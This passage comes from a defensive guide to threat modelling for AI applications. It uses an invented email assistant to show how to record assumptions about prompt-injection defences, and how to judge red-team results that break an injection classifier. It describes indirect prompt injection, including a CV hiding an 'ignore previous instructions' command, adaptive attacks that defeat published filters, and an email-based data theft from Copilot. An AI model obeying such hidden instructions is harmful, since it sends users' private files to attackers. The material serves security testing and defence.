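# Revising a threat model when testing shows a defence is weak, and tracking security assumptions over time

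## Threat models, assumed defences and red-team tests

A threat model is a written account of a system, what could go wrong with it, and what its makers do about each threat. Threat modelling began in software security, and engineers now also use it for AI applications. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of principles by fifteen practitioners, defines threat modelling as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". A threat model may be a diagram with a table of threats, or a few pages of text that a team keeps with its code.

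Every threat model includes assumptions. A team may assume that its filter stops malicious messages, or that users read a request before they approve it, and so set certain dangers aside. If a red-team test later shows that the filter is weak, the team has to find and redo every judgement that relied on it. How hard that is depends largely on what the team wrote down at the start.

### The four questions

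Much threat modelling today follows four questions that Adam Shostack, a security engineer, worked out between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) explains each question and asks people to keep the exact wording, because rephrasings tend to narrow the range of answers. An invented email assistant, built on a large language model (an AI model that reads and writes text), can illustrate the questions. It reads the user's incoming mail, searches their files and can send mail in their name.

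Teams often answer the question "What are we working on?" by describing the system in a data flow diagram, which shows the outside parties, running programs, data stores and the flows of data between them. The assistant's diagram has outside senders, a mailbox, the assistant itself, a file store and a path for outgoing mail. Analysts also draw trust boundaries, lines that data crosses when it passes between parties or components that do not trust each other equally. The most important one here is between the outside senders and the mailbox, because anyone can put text into the mailbox. People do forget to draw these lines. Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, recalls a student on one of his courses who judged a diagram drawn by a language model "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries.

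"What can go wrong?" is the search for threats. Many analysts use STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat whose initials make up the name. Applied to the email assistant, it gives entries such as these:

- Spoofing: a stranger sends mail under a colleague's name.
- Tampering: someone alters a file that the assistant later quotes.
- Repudiation: a user denies having approved a message that the assistant sent.
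- Information disclosure: private files reach an outsider.
- Denial of service: a flood of mail stops the assistant from working.
- Elevation of privilege: a stranger, who is only entitled to send the user mail, gains the use of the assistant's power to search files and send messages.

In the most systematic version of STRIDE, the analyst goes through the system diagram element by element and asks which of the six threat categories apply to each. STRIDE is older than language models. Shostack's PHANTOM-B supplements it for the parts of a system that call a language model, and he keeps STRIDE for the system as a whole.

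A team can answer the question "What are we going to do about it?" by reducing a risk, removing it through a design change, accepting it, or transferring it to somebody else. For example, the assistant's makers could add a filter or take away the assistant's ability to send mail. Shostack also counts it as a useful result when a team knows what it will leave undone and why.

The fourth question is "Did we do a good job?". Shostack writes that this was at first a fairly mechanical check that a diagram existed and that the team had found some threats. He now also takes a longer view, asking for instance whether outside testers and incident reports turn up fewer or milder problems over time. The manifesto's version asks whether the job was "good enough", and Shostack, who helped write the manifesto, thinks this wording draws attention away from the long term. His objection seems right for anyone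 who maintains a threat model over years. When a test defeats a defence, the team has a bad answer to the fourth question and must go back to what can go wrong and what to do about it.

### What assumptions do in a threat model

Applying six threat categories to every element of a diagram soon produces more threats than a team can examine. Analysts rely heavily on assumptions to shorten the list. An assumption is a statement that the threat model relies on without proof, such as "the filter stops hidden instructions". When analysts assume that a defence has a certain strength, it is called an assumed defence.

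Decisions to act on a threat rest on assumptions, and so do decisions to do nothing. Suppose a team worries that users will deny actions they took. It may keep logs, assuming that they are accurate and that nobody can alter them, or it may ignore the threat, assuming that users are honest or have no reason to lie.

All engineers make assumptions about the surroundings of what they build. Security differs, according to *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025), in that "the Environment actively seeks to invalidate the System's assumptions". In passive surroundings, a sound assumption stays sound for a while, but an attacker looks for unsound assumptions and has good reason to start with those on which the most protection depends.

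The best evidence on how people use assumptions in practice comes from a study of 96 threat models of a single system, an online service that generates and delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) collected 640 assumptions from these models. Ninety-one of the modellers were master's students and five were experienced practitioners. They worked on paper from the same data flow diagram in a two-and-a-half-hour session and listed their assumptions on a separate sheet. Two experts then classified each assumption independently and settled their differences by discussion.

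| What the assumption did | Students (602 assumptions) | Experts (38 assumptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded threats | 351 (58%) | 28 (74%) |
| Gave grounds for including a threat | 144 (24%) | 7 (18%) |
| Gave grounds for a threat's priority | 95 (16%) | 1 (3%) |
| Unclear to the researchers | 12 (2%) | 2 (5%) |

Assumptions were most often used to rule out threats. One example, "Encryption keys are stored safely", rules out every attack that begins with a stolen key. About 40% of all the assumptions were that some security function was in place, which makes them assumed defences or close to it.

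The modellers usually did not write down what followed from their assumptions. In 70% of the student assumptions and 58% of the expert ones, they stated only a property of the system. From a typical example, "Passwords are encrypted", a reader cannot tell which threats the writer dropped because of it. Van Landuyt and Joosen report these percentages separately from those for exclusions, but the two groups must overlap. Of 602 student assumptions, 351 excluded threats and 422 gave no consequence, so at least 171 excluded threats without recording which ones. The same is true of at least 12 of the 38 expert assumptions.

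The researchers also judged 39 of the student assumptions implausible, and about a quarter of the students had made at least one. One student wrote that delivery status reports hold nothing useful to an attacker, but the reports reveal who has received and read which document, which is an information disclosure threat.

The percentages are not a precise guide to other settings. All 96 models describe one system, which was not an AI application. Most of the participants were students, fewer than half of whom had heard of STRIDE beforehand, and Van Landuyt and Joosen acknowledge that 38 expert assumptions are too few for a statistical comparison. The session covered only four of the six STRIDE categories, leaving out denial of service and elevation of privilege. The tight time limit probably encouraged participants to drop threats, although the researchers reply that industrial teams work under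 time pressure too. Where a participant had not stated an assumption's role, the classifiers had to infer it. An earlier study of privacy assumptions, on a smart metering system, gave largely similar results, but the same research group ran it using the same method. Despite these limits, the study supports the general pattern that people use assumptions to shorten the list of threats and rarely say which threats they removed.

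### Prompt injection and the email assistant's defences

The main threat to the email assistant is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content an AI system reads so that the system acts for the attacker. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. An applicant hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. Security people call this form indirect because the attacker never interacts with the AI system directly and only writes something it will later process.

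Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection, an older attack on databases that looks similar to prompt injection, by passing a user's input to the database in a form it will never execute as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection. A model receives its developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one run of text, and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to give some parts of the text priority, or mark which parts are data, but the underlying technology has no built-in separation between instructions and data. David C therefore expects prompt injection to remain a residual risk, meaning the risk left after defences have reduced it as far as they can. Shostack, writing in July 2026, calls it "currently unsolvable".

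The email assistant has three defences against prompt injection. The first is an injection classifier, a separate machine-learning model that scans each incoming message and blocks any that appears to contain instructions for the assistant. The second is trained resistance. The developers trained the assistant's underlying model on examples of injected instructions so that it would tend to ignore them. The third is user approval. Ordinary software displays each outgoing message and waits for the user to agree before sending it.

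This set is realistic. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists all three among the protections for Gemini, the company's assistant for mail and documents, with user confirmation for certain risky actions.

The assistant's team rates the classifier "strong" in its first threat model because, in a trial, it caught nearly every message on a list of known injections. The team reasons that hidden instructions cannot steer the assistant if they never reach it, so it drops the threat "a stranger's email causes private files to be sent out". Nobody writes this reasoning down. The team also hasn't looked hard at the other two defences, because they seemed to matter little behind a strong classifier.

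The dropped threat is real. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers. On 3 December 2026, researchers at Cato AI Labs described how a stranger's email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used office assistant, retrieve confidential information and send it to an outside server. Microsoft's protections against injection did not stop the attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft had patched the flaws between September and November, and Cato knew of no customers harmed by them.

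### Red-team tests

Cato's researchers found the Copilot flaws by red-teaming. A red-team test is an authorised attempt to defeat a system's defences to learn how they fail. Either people or software can carry out the attacks. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes both methods at Google. Specialists act out attacks based on realistic user profiles, while automated systems generate and revise attack texts at a scale no human team could match.

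Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The rate means little unless readers know how many tries the attacker had and who was attacking, especially whether they changed their attacks in response to the defence.

A static attack comes from a fixed list, and the tester does not change it in response to the defence. The trial behind the "strong" rating used static attacks. In an adaptive attack, the tester repeatedly revises the attack based on how the defence behaves. Against the email assistant, a tester might send a message with a hidden instruction, see that the classifier blocks it, reword the instruction as a routine step needed to finish the user's task, and send it again, repeating this for as long as time and money allow.

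Fixed lists of attacks are easy to run and repeat, and most red-team evaluations of defences use them, according to *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026). Real attackers learn from their failures, so these tests can make a defence look much stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

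Calling a defence "strong" is therefore incomplete without specifying the attacker. *RAISED* (2026), for example, limits the robustness claims for its defence to static attacks and leaves the adaptive case as an open question. Such care seems to be uncommon in threat models. In the Leuven study, only about 9% of the assumptions referred to an attacker, even by implication.

Suppose a tester adapts their attacks until one gets past the email assistant's classifier. The team can quickly lower the classifier's rating in its threat model. But the threat model has no entry about stolen files to reconsider, because the team removed that threat when it believed the classifier worked. It now lists a weak defence without the danger that the defence was supposed to prevent. If the team had never recorded its belief in the classifier, it would have no rating to correct either. In both cases, the team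 has to restore the threats it dropped because it trusted the classifier.

Van Landuyt and Joosen likewise recommend that when an assumption proves invalid, analysts systematically reconsider the threats they excluded because of it, which requires being able to look up why a given threat is missing. A team that cannot look this up has to go through the whole threat model again or guess which parts to reopen. Going through everything takes a lot of work, and Shostack warns that threat modelling can turn into an endless revisiting of old decisions that slows a project down. The main reason to write assumptions down is that the team can then revisit only the decisions that relied on the invalid one. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) makes a similar point about AI research, that when an assumption proves false, people who have stated it clearly can quickly discard the ideas that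 relied on it. For the email assistant, a single entry linking the classifier's rating to the evidence for it and to the threat the team dropped would have been enough.

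## Recording a defence so that a test can refute it

The email assistant's team rated its classifier "strong", but no test result can clearly contradict that word. If a tester gets one message in fifty past the classifier, the team can still call it strong. According to the *Threat Modeling Project* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, a typical threat model includes "a list of assumptions that can be checked or challenged in the future". The team can make its rating open to challenge by replacing it with an assumption record, which states the assumption, the evidence for it, what depends on it, who owns it and what result would refute it.

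### The claim

"Filter: strong" bundles several claims together. Loscocco, Gregory and Meushaw (2018), in *Assumption-Driven Design*, describe how analysts at the US National Security Agency pull such bundles apart. They take each component in turn and ask what must be true of it for it to work, what must be true of it for other components to rely on it safely, and what must be true of the components it relies on. For the classifier, the answers might be:

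- It recognises hidden instructions.
- It checks every message before the assistant reads it, and holds back the mail if it crashes.
- The mail software passes it the same text that the assistant will read, including text the user cannot see.

Any of these can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own entry. The rest of the example concerns the claim that the classifier recognises hidden instructions.

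To be testable, that claim needs a number and a description of the attacker. For the number, the team chooses "misses at most 1% of attempts". (All figures for the email assistant are illustrative.) *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, recommends a fixed sentence pattern for threats that begins with the source of the threat and what that source must already have. A claim about a defence can start the same way. Here the attacker is an outsider who can email the user, cannot see the classifier's code or scores, and can reword a message after it fails.

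The number of tries matters. If the classifier misses 1% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends ten messages has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of getting at least one through. So the team's original reasoning, that hidden instructions never reach the assistant, fails even if the claim about the classifier is true. The team might still rank the threat low, since the message would also have to get past the model's trained resistance and the user's approval. But that ranking would then depend on two defences the team has not examined.

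The team must also define a miss. In this record, a miss is a message with hidden instructions that reaches the assistant, whether or not the assistant obeys it. A red-team exercise that only records whether files left the system cannot test the claim, because an attack may get past the classifier and then fail when the user refuses to approve the outgoing message.

Finally, the claim applies to one version of the system. Suppose the classifier missed a few injections in the team's first trial, so the developers adjusted it and tried version 1.2 on a fresh list of 300 known injections. Version 1.2 missed none. This result supports the claim for version 1.2 at the trial's settings, but it is weak evidence about version 1.3, or about attachments if the trial used only email text.

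### The evidence and its strength

If the classifier missed 1% of messages like those on the list, the chance of no misses in 300 messages would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean trial of 300 is therefore just large enough to support "at most 1%" at the usual 95% confidence level. With only 30 messages, a classifier that misses 1% would get a clean result about 74% of the time, so a clean result would be very weak evidence for that claim.

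The calculation only covers messages like those on the list, though. The claim is about an attacker who rewords messages after they fail, and nobody in the trial did that. Running more static attacks would reduce the statistical uncertainty but would not test the defence against such an attacker.

Loscocco and colleagues offer a way to make such a gap visible. They write that an assumption is either valid or invalid, but that designers often cannot tell which. They therefore give each assumption a confidence level, such as low, medium or high, and a threshold that this level must reach. A design is finished only when every assumption has reached its threshold. The threshold can vary with the use of the system. For example, the threshold for an assumption about a classifier could reasonably be lower in an assistant that only summarises mail than in one that can also send files. Loscocco and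 colleagues draw on decades of design reviews at the agency but report no trial of the method, and they concede that its benefits are hard to quantify.

"Medium confidence" has some of the same problems as "strong", because two careful analysts can read the same evidence and choose different words. MITRE, a US research non-profit, and MDIC, a medical device consortium, wrote the *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021) with funding from the Food and Drug Administration. The playbook leaves each organisation to decide how to rate its controls, but offers the rule of thumb that a control is more likely to be weak if people find it difficult to threat model. Its example is user-chosen passwords. Someone may choose a weak password, reuse it elsewhere or enter it on a phishing site, so it is hard to say how much protection it provides.

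Basing ratings on the kind of evidence leaves less room for such disagreement. The scale below is this reference's own synthesis.

| Strength | What the team must be able to produce | Example from the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | A statement from the developer, supplier or team | The model's trained resistance, which the team has not tested |
| Passed static attacks | Results from a fixed list, with the number of attacks, date and system version | The classifier after its trial |
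| Withstood adaptive attacks of stated effort | Results from a tester who revised attacks against this defence, with the tries, time and access the tester had | None so far |
| Checked deterministic control | A rule that ordinary software enforces outside the AI model, and a check that it applies on every route | A list of permitted recipients, if the team adds and checks one |

Static and adaptive tests need separate places on the scale because Nasr and colleagues found that their results can differ widely. Deterministic controls come last because a team can usually list the ways they fail and check each one, whereas nobody can check every possible wording of an email.

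The scale ranks evidence but does not give the probability that an attack will fail. An afternoon of adaptive attacks gets the same label as a month of them, so the testing effort has to be recorded beside the label. A deterministic control can also enforce the wrong rule perfectly. For example, the list of permitted recipients will still let the files go to a recipient whose account an attacker has taken over.

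Some defences need two ratings. The email assistant's approval step, for example, relies on both software and a person's judgement. The team could check that no message is sent without a click and rate that part as a checked deterministic control. The assumption that users notice a dangerous message would remain asserted.

### Refuting results and review triggers

Before testing, the team should write down what result would refute the claim. Otherwise, people who depend on the classifier will be tempted to explain away a bad result. The team decides that four or more misses in 100 messages would refute the claim. An adaptive tester sends the messages, all different, in ten series of ten to match the attacker in the claim. If the true miss rate were 1% and the attempts were independent, four or more misses would occur only about 2% of the time.

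Other events, called review triggers, do not refute the claim but give the owner a reason to look at it again. They resemble the signposts in assumption-based planning, a method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army's long-range planning. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines a signpost as an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in how vulnerable an assumption is. It adds that the main difficulty is finding signs that are unambiguous and that nobody has planted to mislead.

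Both conditions rule out some tempting signs. "The classifier seems less reliable" is too vague to oblige anyone to act. "Users have reported more attacks" is more definite, but the opposite sign, a fall in reports, may only mean that attackers have found a way through that nobody notices. MITRE and MDIC similarly warn that people rarely notice when controls that detect attacks break, so these controls are worth much more if they come with a way to test them. The email assistant's team could send a harmless known injection through the classifier every day and treat a miss as a review trigger.

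AWS's examples of triggers for reviewing a whole threat model include new threat intelligence and features that significantly change data flows or affect login, permissions or logging. The classifier's record can list more specific triggers, such as a new classifier version or a decision to let the assistant read attachments. The team should also set a maximum age for the evidence, since attackers can improve while the system stays the same.

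### Dependent threats, impact and owner

Most assumptions in Van Landuyt and Joosen's study had no stated consequence. To avoid this, the record has a field for dependent threats, which are those the team excluded or ranked low because it treated the assumption as true.

Loscocco and colleagues illustrate such dependencies with a company that has only a wired network. The company assumes that the security risks of its connections are acceptable, an assumption that rests on eight narrower ones. When it adds wireless access, at least two of these fail. Outsiders may now be able to reach the servers, and the company's own machines are no longer the only ones that can see its traffic. Because the designers recorded these dependencies, they know they must re-establish the broader assumption, and that encryption is one place to start.

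For the email assistant, the dependent threat is "a stranger's email causes private files to be sent out". The team has to keep this threat in the model so that the record can point to it, and give it the status "excluded" and the identifier of the assumption that excluded it. A reader can then get from the classifier to the threat, or from the threat to the reason the team excluded it.

A threat model often relies on one defence against many threats. AWS points out that if a single control appears in 90% of a team's mitigations, implementing it well reduces the risk from all of those threats. If the control turns out to be weak, all of those threats carry more risk than the team assumed.

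The fields for impact and responsibility come from *Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2014). The book advises teams to file the threats they find as bugs, so that they track them like any other fault. It also has a table for assumptions, with columns for the impact if the assumption is wrong, whom to talk to about it and who is following it up. Separating the last two lets somebody other than the engineer who maintains the classifier be responsible for getting it tested. That engineer knows most about the classifier but may also be least keen to see it fail.

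An owner also has to know that they are the owner. MITRE and MDIC describe threat models which assume that a medical device will sit on a secure network. The hospital is then left with all the responsibility but isn't told which threats to defend against. A team that buys its classifier from a supplier could make the same mistake by writing "supplier" in the owner field. The supplier may be the right one to ask about the classifier, but somebody on the team has to own the decision to rely on it.

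### The classifier's record in full

With these fields, "filter: strong" becomes the following entry. Every detail in it is illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A-01 |
| Claim | The classifier misses at most 1% of attempts to get hidden instructions to the assistant by email |
| Attacker | An outsider who can email the user, cannot see the classifier's code or scores, and can reword a message after it fails |
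| Tries | Up to 10 messages to one user |
| System version | Classifier 1.2 at default settings; email text only |
| Evidence | 0 misses in 300 static attacks, 12 May 2026 |
| Strength now | Passed static attacks |
| Strength required | Withstood adaptive attacks by one tester over one week |
| Refuting result | 4 or more misses in 100 different adaptive messages, sent in ten series of ten |
| Dependent threat | T-07, "a stranger's email causes private files to be sent out" (excluded) |
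| Impact if wrong | Hidden instructions reach an assistant that can search files and send mail; only trained resistance and user approval remain, and the team has tested neither |
| Whom to ask | The engineer who maintains the classifier |
| Owner | The product's security lead |
| Review triggers | New classifier version or settings; new kinds of content, such as attachments; new powers for the assistant; a published attack on a similar classifier; a miss in the daily check; six months since the last test |

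The two strength fields differ as soon as the team writes them, so the record shows, before any red-team test, that the team excluded a serious threat on weaker evidence than it had decided to require. Writing only "filter: strong" would have hidden that gap and the need for a decision. The team can commission an adaptive test, return the threat to the threat model, or release the assistant anyway and record who decided to.

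MITRE and MDIC suggest giving threat model documents to an outside reviewer or a new team member, because the people who wrote them fill gaps from memory. That reader could try to plan a test of the defence from its entry alone. If they have to ask what counts as a miss, the claim needs to be more specific.

### Tools and file formats

A spreadsheet is enough for these records. According to the MITRE and MDIC playbook, spreadsheets and databases work well for large numbers of similar threats, while ticketing systems are better for documenting who approved what. Tickets make it hard to see which parts of a system a team has covered, so MITRE and MDIC advise pairing them with other documents. A team can link the tickets to those documents with shared identifiers such as A-01 and T-07.

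Specialised tools already hold parts of the record. Threat Composer, a free tool from AWS, has a section for assumptions and lets users link each one to threats and mitigations, according to the project description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. It saves threat models as structured text (JSON), which teams can keep alongside their code. The links can replace the dependent threats field, as long as the excluded threat is still in the model. The attacker, evidence and refuting result would probably have to go into the text of the assumption. People could read them there, but software could not easily check for an expired date.

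DefectDojo's software for tracking security problems can import these models. Each threat that includes a threat action becomes a task with an owner and a status, and the task lists the linked mitigations and any assumptions behind them. The person doing the work can then see the assumptions, but the same assumption may appear in a dozen tasks, and somebody would have to find them all after a downgrade.

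AWS also offers an AI system, Security Agent, that writes threat models. AWS says the agent's overview of a system includes the security-relevant assumptions it made. Each threat has fields such as severity, status, prerequisites and evidence, and shows whether the customer or the agent created the entry. The evidence is source code files that support the threat, whereas an assumption record needs evidence that a defence works. The list of the agent's assumptions is a useful start, but nobody has yet agreed to rely on them or to test them.

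The closest match for the evidence fields is in CycloneDX, an OWASP standard for machine-readable lists of a piece of software's contents. Version 2.0 extends it to threat models, including the assumptions behind a design. According to OWASP's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon*, every conclusion in a file will include the technique and tool behind it, the confidence level, the location of the evidence, the time and the party making the claim. A supplier's conclusion and an independent auditor's can appear side by side even if they disagree. This would suit a classifier whose supplier reports no misses while the customer's red team reports several. OWASP planned the release for autumn 2026 and expected approval by the standards body Ecma International in December. Its announcement doesn't mention a field for a refuting result.

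### Recording only load-bearing assumptions

Teams are unlikely to maintain fourteen fields for every assumption. Shostack's rule of thumb is about five threats for each element of a data flow diagram, so even the small email assistant might have 25 threats, many with more than one assumption behind them. Loscocco and colleagues want designers to identify every assumption, but they accept that tracking them all is burdensome without automated tools and advise concentrating on those most relevant to security. A long register that nobody updates may be worse than a short one, because readers will trust outdated entries.

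Only load-bearing assumptions need full records. Dewar uses this term in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a book on RAND's planning method, for the assumptions that a plan's success depends on most. He estimates that any significant plan contains "dozens or hundreds" of assumptions, most of which are either not load-bearing or not vulnerable.

The 1993 report's test for this is to suppose that the assumption is false and ask whether the plan would change significantly. Army planners had assumed that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces. This mattered a great deal to the Army, but its plans would have stayed the same if it had fought alone. They had also assumed that US long-range weapons would be effective, and the plan would have been in serious trouble if the weapons were not. For a threat model, the question is whether the team would change the design or the decision to release.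 The claim about the classifier passes this test, but "Most incoming mail is harmless" fails because the assistant needs the same defences either way.

RAND's method then narrows the list to assumptions that some plausible event could break within the planning period. This second filter is a risky way to decide what to record, because an attacker may break a load-bearing assumption in a way the team has not thought of. The email assistant's team, for example, would have wrongly called its classifier invulnerable.

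The most serious omissions from a register of load-bearing assumptions are those nobody has noticed, because a team cannot ask what would happen if they were false. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind the Army's plan, eight of them implicit. In the sample they printed, they later judged only the implicit ones to be arguably important. This is one case, and the judgement is the researchers' own, but it suggests that the assumptions people write down most readily may not be those that matter most. Dewar recommends showing the list to outsiders and telling them that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which encourages the outsiders to add any that seem obvious to them.

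The register also leaves out assumptions that matter only when another one fails. While the team trusted its classifier, it could truthfully say that weak user approval would not change the design. Once the classifier is in doubt, user approval may be the main thing protecting the user's files from a stranger's email. A simple precaution is to keep one line for each remaining assumption, with its claim and the threats it affects, and to name these fallback defences in the "impact if wrong" field of the full record. The 1993 report also advises planners to include an assumption when in doubt, and to leave out important ones only with the agreement of the organisation's leaders, who will bear the consequences.

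## Deciding whether a test result refutes the assumption

The email assistant's team commissions the adaptive test that record A-01 requires. One tester works for a week and sends 200 different messages with hidden instructions, in twenty series of ten, rewording each message after seeing what happened to the one before. The log lists 16 messages that got past the classifier. (As before, all figures for the email assistant are illustrative.) The record names four or more misses in 100 as the refuting result, so the classifier seems to have failed badly. But a log can mislead in several ways, and the team should rule these out in order:

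1. Was the tested system the deployed one?
2. Do the successes reproduce?
3. Did the judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded, score them correctly?
4. Does the tester match the attacker in the claim, and did they make enough attempts to support a conclusion?
5. Does the fault lie in the configuration, the implementation, the coverage or the principle of the defence?

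The early checks take minutes and the later ones can take days. Debating whether a defence works in principle is of little use if it was switched off during the test.

### The tested system and the deployed one

A-01 covers classifier 1.2 at its default settings, reading email text. Testers often attack a slightly different system, such as a newer build or the classifier without the mail software in front of it. A message that gets past the classifier in such a test might fail in the product, where the mail software strips some formatting first. The team can compare the version and settings in the log with those on the live system, then send a few of the successful messages through a real mailbox. If the tester had attacked version 1.3, the result would not refute a claim about 1.2, but it would be a good reason to test 1.2 the same way.

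Public tests seldom answer this question for a particular product. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 leading models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models. But the organisers had placed the models partway through a prepared conversation, often with simulated tools. The results are therefore useful evidence about trained resistance, the email assistant's second defence, but weaker evidence about any finished product. The organiser, Gray Swan, has since repeated the competition several times. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has also opened a bounty for attacks on "production agent harnesses", the software that companies run around their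 models.

### Reproducing a success

A classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so a real miss should recur when the tester resends the message, and all 16 do. The results of attacks on the assistant itself are less predictable, because a language model's output is partly random. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that an attack success rate measured in one session may not be reproduced in another. They suggest using a series of runs to get a rough benchmark.

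The team should keep a successful attack in the log even if it fails when repeated. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model. None succeeded when sent once, but when the researchers sampled 100 answers to each request, a fairly strict automated judge found at least one harmful answer to half of the requests. An attack that works one time in twenty is still useful to an attacker who can send twenty emails. The log should therefore give a frequency, such as "3 successes in 20 repeats", instead of a yes or no.

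### Errors in scoring

A person reads the email assistant's log and finds that two of the 16 misses were miscounted. The logging script counted every delivered message as a miss, but the classifier had sent these two to a quarantine folder that the assistant never reads. That leaves 14 misses, six in the first 100 messages and eight in the second 100.

This was easy to check because ordinary software records where each message went. Scoring is much harder when success means that a model wrote something harmful. Nguyen and colleagues tested jailbreaks, attempts to make a model answer requests it should refuse. One attack, which translated the request into a less common language, succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time according to a stricter judge. On one model, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back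 into English.

A team can measure its judge against human labels. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, did this with 596 responses. A classifier built for the job found 97% of the harmful responses, but about 17% of those it flagged were harmless. Three small chat models that Gao prompted as judges raised fewer false alarms but found only between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. Gao did not tune their prompts, which may partly explain these results. For a judge that flags too much, Gao suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful.

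That correction can fail badly when real successes are rare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the underlying relation:

reported rate = (share of real successes the judge finds × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly counts × (1 − true rate))

Suppose a judge detects 95% of real successes and wrongly counts 3% of failures as successes. If the true success rate is 1%, the expected reported rate is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.99, or about 3.9%. A defence that meets its claim of a 1% success rate would therefore appear to miss it, and about three quarters of the reported successes would be false. On a calibration set where half the attempts succeed, the same judge has a precision of 97%, so multiplying the reported rate by that precision would barely change it. When successes are this rare, someone should read all the reported successes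 and a sample of the reported failures.

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, found that success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. The drop disappeared when they turned off the judge's randomness, which makes scores repeatable but doesn't prevent the judge from making the same mistake every time.

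### The attacker in the test and the attacker in the claim

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, sort attackers by their access and knowledge. The attacker in A-01 is a mixture of two of their types, one who controls content that the system will later read and one who can send many queries and learn from the responses.

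The tester had much the same access as the attacker described in A-01. They could send mail and learn whether each message had reached the assistant, but could not see the classifier's code or scores. If they had seen the scores, the 14 misses would not refute A-01 as written, but the team would have to ask whether it had described too weak an attacker.

The original trial used only static attacks, so it does not match the claim. How much this matters depends on how far static and adaptive results usually differ.

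### What *The Attacker Moves Second* found

The best-known evidence is the October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
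| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | About 90% or more for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; MELON 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

The researchers used four families of attack. Gradient methods calculate which changes to a text would push the model towards the attacker's goal. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. Search methods keep a pool of candidate attacks and have a language model rewrite the promising ones. In the fourth family, human attackers, more than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. In all four, the attacker repeatedly proposes a text, scores the result, selects the best attempts and updates the approach. The researchers chose attacks to suit each defence, so no defence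 faced all four families.

Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks on these defences succeeded as little as 1% of the time. Adaptive search raised the success rate above 95% for both.

The results vary more across individual models. The 1% figure is for Spotlighting on a model already trained to resist injection, where the search attack succeeded 99% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attacks beat Spotlighting 28% of the time. On GPT-5 Mini, static attacks never succeeded, while the search attack succeeded 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 69% against sandwiching, compared with 75% with no added defence. So Spotlighting probably gave GPT-5 Mini some protection. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have broken this model too, which is plausible, but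 they did not show it.

The human results also show that a defence can be weak even when most attacks on it fail. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 tries per scenario. Yet most individual human submissions failed. Against MELON, for example, no more than 2.4% of them worked on any model.

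The email assistant's classifier is a filter, so the study gives its team good reason to doubt A-01 but does not refute it. The search attack received the filters' confidence scores, which A-01's attacker cannot see. The human participants got past every filter without knowing which defences they faced, but they were attacking different filters, so the team still needs to test its own classifier.

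### Later evidence on static and adaptive tests

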